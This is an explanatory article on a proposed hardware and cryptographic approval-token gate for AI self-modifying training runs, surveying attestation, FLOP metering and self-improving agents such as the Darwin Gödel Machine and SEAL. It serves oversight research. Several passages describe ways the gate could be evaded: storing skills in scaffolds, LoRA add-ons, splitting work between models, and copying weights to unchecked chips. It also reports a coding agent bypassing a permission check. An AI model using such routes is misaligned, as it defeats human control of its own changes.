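# Cryptographic attestation as a gate on AI self-modification

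## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A cryptographic gate on self-modification is a proposed safety mechanism for advanced AI systems that nobody has built. It consists of a rule and the machinery to enforce it. The rule is that no training run that changes an AI system's own weights, architecture or objective may take effect until an oversight body has issued an approval token, a signed, time-limited digital message permitting that one run. Self-modification means a change to any of those three things that the AI system itself starts, designs or carries out.

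Under the rule, a developer that wants to train a model needs approval from the oversight body, which might be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of people who each hold part of a key. The developer's chips must check for the token and not run the training without it. This is unusual because an ordinary licence relies on the holder's obedience and on inspectors who might discover a breach, while the gate would put the check inside hardware that the developer owns, where it has to work even against the developer's wishes.

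### What a training run changes

Imagine a company whose AI model writes software, and call the current model version 7. Version 7 consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Its architecture is the arrangement of calculations that combines those weights with an input to produce an output, including how many layers there are and what feeds into what. Its objective is the score that training is meant to raise, in this case the share of programming tasks on which the model's code passes the tests. A training run repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to raise that score. During the run, the training software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

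Suppose version 7, working as an agent, collects 50,000 programming tasks it has already solved, writes a script to train itself on them, and proposes to run it. The run would produce a new checkpoint, version 8. Version 8 is only a file until somebody commits it, meaning they deploy it in place of version 7 or start the next round of training from it.

Stopping the change before that point is safer than testing version 8 in use and withdrawing it if it misbehaves, because a later version may already have inherited its faults. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe a very similar case in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*. A coding agent finds a workaround that bypasses a permission check, earns a high score for it and stores it as a reusable skill. A later model that trains on the agent's work may then inherit the workaround. If a few hundred of the 50,000 tasks contain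 such workarounds, version 8 can learn them and pass them on to version 9, after which deleting the original tasks no longer helps. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a candidate update separate from the active system until someone has assessed it.

### From a hash to an approval token

The oversight body has to know which training run it is approving, and it cannot learn this by inspecting the finished weights or repeating the training. Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* points out that training does not produce the same result twice and that retraining costs too much to serve as a check. The evidence therefore has to be collected during the run.

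Its basic ingredient is the hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same fingerprint. Changing one weight in version 7 changes the fingerprint completely, and with a good formula there is no practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. The company can therefore identify the proposed run to the oversight body by sending hashes of version 7, the training script and the 50,000 tasks, without handing over the files. The hashes don't show whether the tasks are safe to train on, so the oversight body, or somebody it trusts, must examine the tasks to determine that. Version 8 doesn't exist yet and so has no hash, which means an approval given in advance can specify only the inputs to the run.

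A digital signature shows who approved a message. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since. In the simplest version of the gate, the oversight body signs a message containing the three hashes and an expiry date, and that signed message is the token. If version 7 swaps in other tasks after the approval, their hash won't match the one in the token, so the token is useless.

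So far, however, the check is only software on the company's machines, and the company could delete it. Attestation is meant to address this problem. An attestation is a signed report from a chip identifying the hardware and the software it loaded. Before releasing the token, the oversight body can demand this report and compare it with the hash of the approved software, the version that still contains the check.

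The report can be trusted only if the key that signed it can be, so each chip needs a root of trust: a key that the owner cannot copy and a first piece of code that the owner cannot replace. Some commercial chips already have one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the one on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture, the chip verifies the signature on its basic software as it starts, and a separate processor verifies the chip's attestation reports. The H100 also contains a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected region that shields code and data from the rest of the machine and its owner. The training program could run inside the TEE, where the company could not change it partway through.

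At the end of the run, the chips could sign the hash of version 8 together with the hashes of its ingredients, and the company's other machines could refuse to load any model without such a record. This restricts only the machines that perform the check, so a copy of version 8 would still run on an ordinary computer.

### Approval before an AI improves itself

The proposal combines two lines of thought that developed separately. It has no single founding paper, and the older documents in each line contain only half of it.

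One is a political principle from the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of AI scientists from China and Western countries. The statement came out of a two-day meeting in Beijing in March 2024 on technical risks and possible regulation, which the research organisation FAR.AI describes in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The first red line is that no AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve the step and help carry it out. It covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so a company could not avoid the rule by calling version 8 a different model.

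The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. They also asked governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. But they did not say who gives approval, in what form, or how an outsider would know that a developer had obtained it. A later statement from the same series, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, goes further by stating that developers must demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross lines such as those from Beijing, but it does not specify a mechanism either.

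In later work on self-improving AI, Gong and colleagues argue that the power to approve a lasting change should stay separate from the ability to propose one. They say the separation should be strictest when an update alters the tests or the update procedure, because approval must then rest with an authority that the update cannot modify or replace. In the example, version 7 might rewrite both its training script and the program that grades its tasks. If that program also decides whether version 8 is acceptable, version 7 has in effect approved its own changes. Gong and colleagues warn that using a different grader is not enough to solve this problem, because two graders can share the same blind spots.

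Small versions of this separation exist in research software. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes AHE, a system that keeps its verifier out of the files that can be edited, and L3M, which requires someone other than the optimising program to control the specifications and evaluation criteria. Such measures restrain the AI system but do little to restrain the company running it, which can presumably edit whatever it likes. An outside oversight body would be there to restrain the company.

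This line of work uses cryptography mainly to keep records. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) proposes a signed log of every self-modification, which a system's operators could add to but not delete from. The log is modeled on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Such a log would let an investigator find out later that version 7 had trained version 8. The gate is more ambitious because it would have to stop version 8 from taking effect.

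### Chips that report on their own use, or limit it

The other line of thought starts from the need for many specialised chips in large training runs. Chips are much easier to count and control than ideas or data. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes an early scheme in which chips would save snapshots of a model's weights from time to time and store their hashes. Inspectors would later compare the records from a sample of chips with the training the developer had declared. Accounting for the runs it did carry out would help the developer prove that it had not carried out a forbidden one.

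Shavit's chips only report on the computations they run, but those in the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, by Petrie and colleagues, could also refuse to run them. FlexHEG stands for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", a design in which a second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, monitors what the chip does. It might, for example, require a developer to hold an unexpired licence to run computations of a certain size. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some variant was technically feasible, but they listed several technical problems still to be solved. By June 2025 the general idea had reached diplomats. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists hardware attestation as one of four ways to check on AI developers, along with audits, tamper-resistant software records and protection for whistleblowers.

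The proposal closest to the gate is what Ansari calls multiparty cryptographic control of training runs. Several authors have suggested versions of it, in which a large run cannot begin until every required party, or in one version a majority of a set of governments, has signed off cryptographically. Ansari compares it to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Ansari surveys 20 hardware mechanisms and rates this one, among others, "speculative", the lowest of four grades of readiness. There is no prototype, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory fails to respond, who chooses the signatories, or how much delay the signing would add.

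Nearly all these proposals use the size of a training run as the trigger, as does *Article IV* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would leave runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP free of oversight (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers), and a run discovered above the permitted thresholds would have to halt until an international agency approved its continuation. The Beijing red line depends instead on who is doing the improving. The two triggers are hard to combine because a chip can count operations but can't detect whether a person or version 7 wrote the training script, since the arithmetic is the same in both cases. A gate in hardware would therefore have to require a token for every training run, whoever designed it, or rely on the developer to declare which runs count as self-modification.

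Even requiring a token for every run works only if the chip can recognise a training run and match it to its description. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) separates three things a chip might certify: how much computing it did, what kind of work it was, and the detailed properties of the model or the data. Confirming that the company trained on the approved 50,000 tasks and no others requires the third. In April 2026, Ansari judged that TEEs on AI chips still needed research and development before they could support such checks to the standard a regulator would want.

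### How much of AI development AI already does

The principle in the Beijing statement was largely precautionary in 2024. It has become more pressing because AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems. *When AI builds itself* (2026), published by Anthropic, a leading developer, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

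Other results in the same article concern research more directly. Anthropic regularly gives its models a program that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. The average speed-up was about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Results were more mixed for choosing what to work on. In 129 moments where a researcher had taken a detour, a judging model rated the best Claude model's suggested next step above the researcher's 64% of the time, but where the researcher had chosen well, the figure was only about 20%. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says that it has not reached that point.

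An outside estimate followed on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had access to Anthropic's internal data. According to the conclusions that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that the use of AI accounts for around 80% of the acceleration.

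Readers have to take some of this on trust, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One much-repeated figure deserves less trust than the rest because it comes from informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In those polls, staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

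People still direct the work. METR heard that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), read the report as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. A version 7 that writes most of the script while an engineer supervises is therefore consistent with reported practice, but one that proposes and runs its own training from start to finish is still somewhat ahead of it.

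Whether a gate could control either depends on three things. The first is whether the oversight body can verify that the run it permitted is the run that produced version 8. The second is whether the hardware can be trusted when the company has the chips in its own building and may have the money and motive to make them attest falsely. The third is whether the company can avoid the gate by training on chips that don't check for a token, or in a country that doesn't require one. Anthropic describes training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos", which suggests that such avoidance would be hard to detect.

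## What counts as self-modification

It is often unclear whether an AI system itself started, designed or carried out a change. For example, version 7 might pick the 50,000 tasks while an engineer writes the script, or it might write the script while an engineer types the command to launch it. The chips can't identify who ordered a run, so the rule needs another way to decide such cases.

Existing definitions don't settle what counts as self-modification. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), divides an AI agent into the model's weights and its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control software around the model. It defines self-improvement as a lasting change to either part that draws on something the agent produced by running, such as its attempts at a task. The agent does not have to order the change. When a developer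 trains a model on the model's own scored attempts, a common method, the change therefore meets the definition even if people plan every detail.

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post about the duties of company directors, uses a much narrower definition. It reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that make lasting changes to the mechanisms behind their own intelligence, get better at doing so with each round, and face little human approval. This definition may help a board spot a system that has slipped out of management's control. It would be circular as a trigger for the gate, because a developer could escape outside approval by showing that its own staff approve each change.

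### Covering all training, or recording who ordered it

One solution is a blanket rule that requires a token for certain training runs, no matter who ordered them. The rule might cover every run above a set size, or every run that starts from the weights of a listed model, which the chips could recognise by its hash. Nobody would have to establish who wrote the script. The rule would burden ordinary research, because an engineer's routine experiment would need the same approval as version 7's attempt to retrain itself. The oversight body would have to examine many harmless requests, and might start approving requests without much thought. A minimum size would reduce the number of requests, but small runs would then need no approval.

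The alternative is a records rule, which would require a token only when the developer's logs show that an AI system ordered or designed the run. A person who starts a run would sign for it with a private key, and human-led research would continue without delay. But a signature proves only that a person or program used the key. An agent may have access to an engineer's key, an engineer may sign a script without reading it, and the developer, which the gate is supposed to restrain, keeps the logs.

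The records rule must also distinguish AI assistance from AI design. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. If any AI contribution counts, nearly every run at such a company needs a token, and the records rule becomes a blanket rule. If only fully autonomous runs count, an employee can exempt a run with one click. So of the two rules, only the blanket rule could work without trusting the developer's account of who did what. Records could still help the oversight body decide which requests to examine most closely.

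### The European Union's test for a new model

European Union regulators already have to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and a company that modifies somebody else's model may become a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as training the original did.

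The full text (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025) sets fallback thresholds for a modifier that can neither find out nor estimate the original amount of compute. The threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if the law classes the original model as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP otherwise. The Commission chose a relative test because a given change takes more compute in a larger model.

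Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data, so to reach the one-third threshold, a company that retrains all of a model's weights would need about a third as much data as the original training used. Suppose version 7 was trained on 10 trillion words and the 50,000 tasks contain 2,000 words each. One pass through the tasks covers 100 million words, or 0.001% of the original amount. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) falls below the threshold. It adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The rules became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

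This test applies only to outsiders, so changing the fraction would not make it a test for self-modification. The Commission treats anything the original provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's life, however much computing it uses. To decide who made a change, it looks partly at who controls the weights. If version 7 retrained itself in its maker's data centre, the result would presumably count as the company's further development of the same model. The company would have to keep assessing the risks if the model is in the systemic-risk class, but the guidelines do not require it to get approval first. They were written to divide duties between companies and give no role to an AI system that acts on its own account.

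### Four cases

The table shows how the blanket rule and the records rule would treat four kinds of change.

| Change | Blanket rule | Records rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent launches a fine-tune of its own weights | Caught, if the run is above any minimum size | Caught, if the log is honest |
| An AI designs a successor that people then train | Caught, if the rule covers new models as well as listed ones | Caught only if design work counts |
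| Somebody trains a small add-on set of weights | Caught only if there is no minimum size and the check includes add-ons | Caught only if an AI ordered or designed it |
| An agent rewrites its prompts, memory or tools | Missed | Missed |

The clearest case is an agent that fine-tunes itself. SEAL, the system described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), comes close. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. Software fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. The model learns to write better self-edits from the ones that help most. After two rounds of this, a model with 7 billion weights answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 32.7% before any fine-tuning and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. Fine-tuning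 on study material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, produced 46.3%.

If every trial version of the model needed a token, two rounds of SEAL would require 500 approvals, because each round tested five self-edits for each of 50 passages. Each trial took 30 to 45 seconds to train and test, so all 500 would take about four to six hours if run one after another. If only committed changes needed a token, two approvals would be enough, one at the end of each round. But the discarded trials determined what the committed model learned, so the oversight body would also want records of them. A log that records only who started the job would list SEAL as human-ordered because the researchers set up the loop, even though the model supplied the training material.

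Version 7 might instead design version 8 from scratch and leave the training to the engineers. A literal reading of the rule would allow this, because version 7's own weights stay the same. The rule would then miss the oldest form of the worry, which Ren and colleagues trace to I. J. Good's 1966 description of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design more capable successors. A gate would have to cover successors, as the Beijing red line does, because developers could otherwise split the work between models. Zweiger and colleagues mention that one model could write the self-edits and a separate model could learn from them. Neither model would be modifying itself, but together they would do what SEAL does.

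Small add-ons can make a modification harder to detect. SEAL uses a common method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set that the software uses to adjust them as the model runs. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, an add-on might consist of two grids of 4,096 by 16. Together these hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original, and multiplying them gives a correction to every weight in the large grid. Because the original file and its hash stay the same, a machine that checked only that file would load the altered system as an approved one. The check therefore has to cover every file loaded with the model.

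Frequent changes are harder to handle. Continual learning researchers want models that keep learning while in use. Zweiger and colleagues tried this by giving SEAL a stream of passages, each triggering a new self-edit, and found that its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. If a later system overcomes this forgetting, it might change its weights whenever it reads something new, and nobody could examine each change by hand. The oversight body could approve the learning procedure in advance, but it would be approving training on data that does not exist yet. Ren and colleagues describe networks that alter some of their own weights while processing an input, which leaves no separate training run for the gate to stop.

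A rule that checks only a model's weights does not cover an agent that rewrites its scaffold, the code around the model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. In each of 80 rounds, their system picked an agent from an archive, and that agent studied its own test results, proposed a new feature and edited its own code to add it. The system then tested the new agent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and archived it if it could still edit code. After about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems, up from 20.0%. It had gained more precise tools for editing files, and it made several attempts at a problem before choosing the best one.

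These gains carried over to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original code solved 19.0% of problems and the evolved code 59.5%, without any training. Earlier improvements also seem to have helped produce later ones, because progress soon tapered off in a comparison where the original agent made all the changes. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the method of choosing agents fixed, and left retraining the underlying model to future work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* names two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making changes can itself be changed.

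The gate could also cover scaffolds, but the oversight body would then have to approve edits to text files and programs on ordinary computers, including every new entry in an agent's memory. Leaving scaffolds out would let developers and agents bypass the gate. Ren and colleagues point out that an agent can store the same skill as a tool, an instruction, a memory or a change to its weights, so an agent that needs a token to change its weights can often store the skill elsewhere. It can also rewrite the instructions that tell it what to pursue without changing the objective used in training. The best argument for gating only weights is that the underlying model limits what a scaffold can achieve, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, but their results suggest that a system may start far below that limit.

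### Software that approves its own changes

Software gates can cover changes to a scaffold as well as to weights. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the Darwin Gödel Machine and its relatives back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. As Ren and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, describe it, the program searches for rewrites of its own code and adopts one only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected total future reward. The proof must account for any later rewrites that might follow. The program can rewrite any part of itself on this condition, including the part that searches for proofs.

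The Gödel machine therefore has a very strict gate, but no outsider controls it. The proof concerns the machine's own reward, so a rewrite that disabled an off switch would pass if the machine could prove that it increased that reward. Practical systems also cannot produce such proofs. Zhang and colleagues, who replaced proof with benchmark results, give the example of a new testing tool that might help one coding agent and confuse another.

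Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, replaced it with a statistical test. Their Statistical Gödel Machine trains the current version and the proposed version several times, using the same random starting point for each pair, and records the differences in score. It then calculates a cautious lower estimate of the true improvement. In the simplest version the formula is

L = m − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

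where m is the average difference, n is the number of pairs, a and b are the smallest and largest differences possible, and δ is the accepted risk of error. The gate accepts the change only if L is above zero. With 30 pairs, a 10% risk and differences that can range from −10 to +10 percentage points, the average gain must exceed about 3.9 points. With six pairs it must exceed about 8.8. To stop mistakes from accumulating, the system divides a fixed total risk among successive proposals.

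Wu and colleagues tried ten rounds of proposals on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. The gate accepted one, a change to two training settings that raised average accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56% over 30 pairs. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger pictures, a change to the way training blends images scored 2.9 points higher in four short trials. But in 12 longer trials it reached 72.62%, against 76.65% for the existing settings, and the gate rejected it.

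This is good evidence that the test can filter out false improvements, but only weak evidence that it would work in frontier training. The proposals were preset or random adjustments to training settings, the experiments involved no language models, and the standard setup used a single graphics card. A developer can't train a frontier model 30 times to decide whether to keep one change. The test also defines harm as a lower score. A model that had become much better at breaking into computers would pass if its score rose, even though the oversight body might want to stop it because of that ability.

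*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a mechanism closer to the approval token. In Antahkarana, Soni's software for running agents, a control program examines each proposed action and issues a signed, single-use token if it allows the action. The component that carries out actions requires a matching token. Soni checked all 291 reachable states of a simplified model of this process and found none in which an action bypassed the control program. The same check detected the faults in three versions that Soni had broken on purpose. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter language model, the software blocked all 432 attempts to trigger actions through malicious instructions.

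These tokens authorise actions. A separate gate checks changes to the system itself and accepts a change only if independently verified accuracy rises. The part that proposes changes cannot edit the criteria. In one run, a small model went from 20% to 70% accuracy by adopting a strategy it had proposed. The gate rejected one change that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate. For changes to its safety policy, Antahkarana may adopt stricter rules by itself but needs a person to approve looser ones. An oversight body could use the same distinction to reduce its workload, although it is much easier to tell which of two numerical limits is stricter than which of two sets of weights is safer.

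Soni acknowledges that the results are self-graded and that the exhaustive checks cover small models of the control logic, not the learned components or the full code. The tokens also rely on HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check a token. This is reasonable inside a system that one operator controls. But on chips in a developer's building, anyone who extracted the key could forge approvals, so the gate needs signatures that a chip can check but not create.

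Neither experiment tested a gate against the machine's owner, who could edit or remove the software. They also didn't require tracking a single training run across thousands of chips for weeks, or verifying that the final checkpoint came from the approved data.

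## Designs for the approval token and the chips that check it

Published designs each cover part of the way from a developer's request to an approved checkpoint, and nobody has yet joined the parts together.

Suppose version 7's proposed run would occupy 1,000 chips for 24 hours, because the model writes many new solutions to each of the 50,000 programming tasks and then trains on the ones that pass. A gate assembled from the published parts would handle the run like this:

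1. The company hashes version 7's weights, the training code (including the file that sets the architecture), the 50,000 tasks, and the grading program that defines the objective.
2. It sends the oversight body these hashes, the amount of computing it wants, the ID numbers of its chips, and any files the reviewers need to examine.
3. The oversight body reviews the request and, if it approves, signs a token.
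4. Each chip checks the signature and compares the token with its own ID number and the files it has loaded.
5. During the run, a meter on each chip subtracts the work done from an allowance.
6. At the end, the chips sign a closing attestation, which ties the hash of version 8 to the token and to the amount of computing used.
7. Before loading version 8, every machine under the rule looks for a valid closing attestation.

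Research software can already do the hashing and produce something like the closing attestation. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform where an engineer submits a model, a dataset and training settings. The platform runs the training, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the record, so an outsider can later detect an altered file. But whoever runs the platform could train on something else and sign a false record, so the gate needs chips to do the signing.

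The new solutions in this example are also a difficulty, because they are training data that doesn't exist when the company sends its request. The token can specify only the tasks and the programs that write and grade the solutions, so the chips would have to record the solutions as the run produces them.

### What the token contains

The token is a message, m, together with a signature on it:

m = H(weights) ‖ H(code) ‖ H(data) ‖ H(objective) ‖ FLOP budget ‖ chip list ‖ one-time number ‖ expiry date

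token = (m, Sign(k, m))

H is the hash function, ‖ means that one item follows another, and k is the oversight body's private key. The signature covers the whole message, so the company can't raise the budget or extend the expiry date without invalidating the signature. Each field prevents one kind of cheating, provided the chip is equipped to check that field.

| Field | Cheat it prevents | What the chip needs |
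|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Starting from an unapproved model | Access to the weights as they load |
| Hash of the code | Changing the method or architecture after approval | Access to the program as it loads |
| Hash of the data | Adding or swapping tasks | A view of everything that enters the run |
| Hash of the objective | Rewarding something the reviewers did not approve | Access to the grading program |
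| FLOP budget | Training for longer than approved | A meter the owner can't reset |
| Chip list | Using one token on thousands of other chips | An ID number the owner can't change |
| One-time number | Using the same token twice | Memory the owner can't rewind, or fresh random numbers |
| Expiry date | Saving approvals to use after a ban | A clock the owner can't set back |

Existing designs mostly deal with the lower half of the table. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposed a licence containing only an allowance, a chip ID, a licence number and a signature. The example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, that would last about a week.

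Such a licence lets one chip run, whatever it computes. Adding the four hashes would turn it into an approval of one training run, but the hashes are the hardest fields to check. A large model is spread over many chips, so each chip would have to hash its own piece and the system would have to combine the results. To confirm the data hash, a trusted device must see every file that enters the run.

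Petrie's licence also has no expiry date, so an owner could stockpile licences for a time when regulators stop issuing them. Petrie suggests that before regulators issue more licences, they ask for an attestation that the chip has used its old ones. An expiry date would be simpler, but it only works if the chip has a reliable clock.

### Metering the run

The budget for the example is the number of chips multiplied by their useful speed and by the number of seconds in a day:

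1,000 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

That is 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per chip. The whole run is about three and a half times the size at which the draft treaty described earlier would begin oversight.

A chip running at the expected speed would use up an allowance of exactly 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in about 24 hours and 18 minutes. In Petrie's 2024 proposal, the chip then halts and looks for another licence, and if it finds none, it reports an error and does no more work. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, a US research organisation, in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, so a second day of training would take 100 days. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises all-or-nothing controls because a full shutdown also stops other work on the same machines, and proposes hardware that can slow AI work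 by degrees.

If one chip used up its budget early, it could hold up the other 999, since chips in a large run usually have to wait for one another's results. The oversight body would therefore have to add some margin to each budget or let chips share a budget.

Breakdowns are a bigger problem, because in Petrie's 2024 design a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its licence. If the example run crashed after 12 hours and the company restarted all the chips, it would need new licences for the second half, and the oversight body would have to check that the run had really stopped at that point. Hourly licences of 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP would limit the loss to an hour's allowance, but the run would then use 24,000 licences instead of 1,000, and each chip would have to keep a record of which ones it had used.

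A chip may have little memory for recording used licences. Petrie suggests recording them in tiny fuses that the chip can blow but not restore. He estimates, however, that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. At one fuse per hourly licence, 240 fuses would last ten days. Alternatively, the chip can generate a random number at start-up and accept only a licence that contains it. It can then reject old licences without recording them, but its owner has to contact the regulator every time the chip restarts.

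Designers also disagree about what to count. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the aim was only to switch chips on or off. Cycle counts limit training only loosely. If engineers raised a chip's useful speed from 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, the same number of cycles would allow 25% more training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists other candidates, including arithmetic operations, data sent to memory or between chips, and energy. Metering several at once would make tampering harder, since an attacker would have to keep all the readings consistent.

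Adding up FLOP across chips can count the same work twice. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a chip that does 2,000 FLOP of work and sends the result to a second chip, which does another 1,000 and sends it back labelled 3,000. If the first chip adds this to its own 2,000, it reports 5,000, although the true total is 3,000. They propose that each chip keep a separate count for every contributing chip and send the full list with its data. A chip that receives two figures for the same contributor keeps the higher one. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so the list would be about 28 kilobytes for 1,000 chips and about 30 megabytes for a million.

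A developer could still try to reset the count by ending a run, saving the result and feeding it into a new run as outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest either having an auditor vouch for outside data or delaying its use. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP per run and a three-month wait, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> by restarting. The gate's tokens also name the checkpoint from which each run starts, so an oversight body could add up the computing used to produce that checkpoint and all its ancestors before approving more.

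### Checks before, during and after the run

A check at the start of a run is the least wasteful, since it stops an unapproved run before it produces anything. But if that is the only check, the company can start the run with the approved tasks and swap in others an hour later.

Checks during the run can catch the swap, enforce the budget, and make permission to continue depend on how training is going. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would block further training if the developer had skipped a required safety test, or if the result showed a capability above a set limit. In the paper's example, the chips might pause every six hours until they receive a signed test result for the latest checkpoint. The pauses would delay training, and somebody would have to check that the developer had run the tests properly.

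A single token issued in advance would satisfy the rule as stated, but the oversight body would have to issue it before version 8 was finished. Requiring a second token at commit would let the body test the new model before deciding. By then, though, the company might have copied version 8 to a machine that doesn't check for tokens.

Encryption could close that route. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests chips that prevent the weights of powerful models from being moved to unapproved devices. The training chips would release version 8 only in encrypted form, and only chips with the same controls could decrypt it. A copied file would be useless on any other chip unless someone had extracted a key from a chip that could decrypt it.

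All of these checks also depend on the developer describing its work honestly. In a scheme from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the developer declares whether each job is training or ordinary use, and which parts of memory will hold the weights and the training data. Software on the machines then checks the model, data and code. To guard against chips that evade the checks, compliant chips would require a certificate from neighbouring chips showing that they run the required software. Each chip could also have a counter that only goes up and records how long the chip ran without approved firmware, the low-level code that controls it. The counter wouldn't prevent a violation, but an inspector who read it later would see that one had occurred.

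### Checks in release software

The check is easiest to put in the software that companies use to move models from one stage of work to the next. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose an "attestation-aware promotion gate" in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. Before a model or dataset enters training, fine-tuning or deployment, the software looks for signed claims about its origin, such as which data, code and settings produced it. A hash ties the claims to that exact file. The software then allows the file, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine.

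Tan and colleagues give the example of an unsigned model from a public website, in a format that could run hidden code when opened. The gate would quarantine the file and list what was missing. The researchers have so far published a plan for testing the system but no results. They also accept that scans and signatures can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off.

This gate protects a company from outsiders, and the company can switch it off. An oversight body could still use it as a ready-made format for requests and closing attestations, since the claims cover nearly everything needed for the token's first four fields.

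### Checks in firmware

Petrie's 2024 design puts the licence check in firmware. Many chips, including the H100, start only with firmware signed by the manufacturer. According to Nvidia's product documents, the H100 also rejects older versions, so the owner can't simply remove the check or go back to a version without it.

When the chip starts, the firmware looks for a licence that has the right chip ID, a higher number than any licence used before, a sensible allowance and a valid signature. If it finds one, it records the number, adds the allowance to the meter and lets the chip work normally. The main attraction is that an update could add the check to chips already in data centres. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, with deployment possible within a year.

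One drawback is that a single flawed release could leave every chip that never updates with a way around the check. Another is that the firmware controls only whether a chip runs and does not inspect what it computes.

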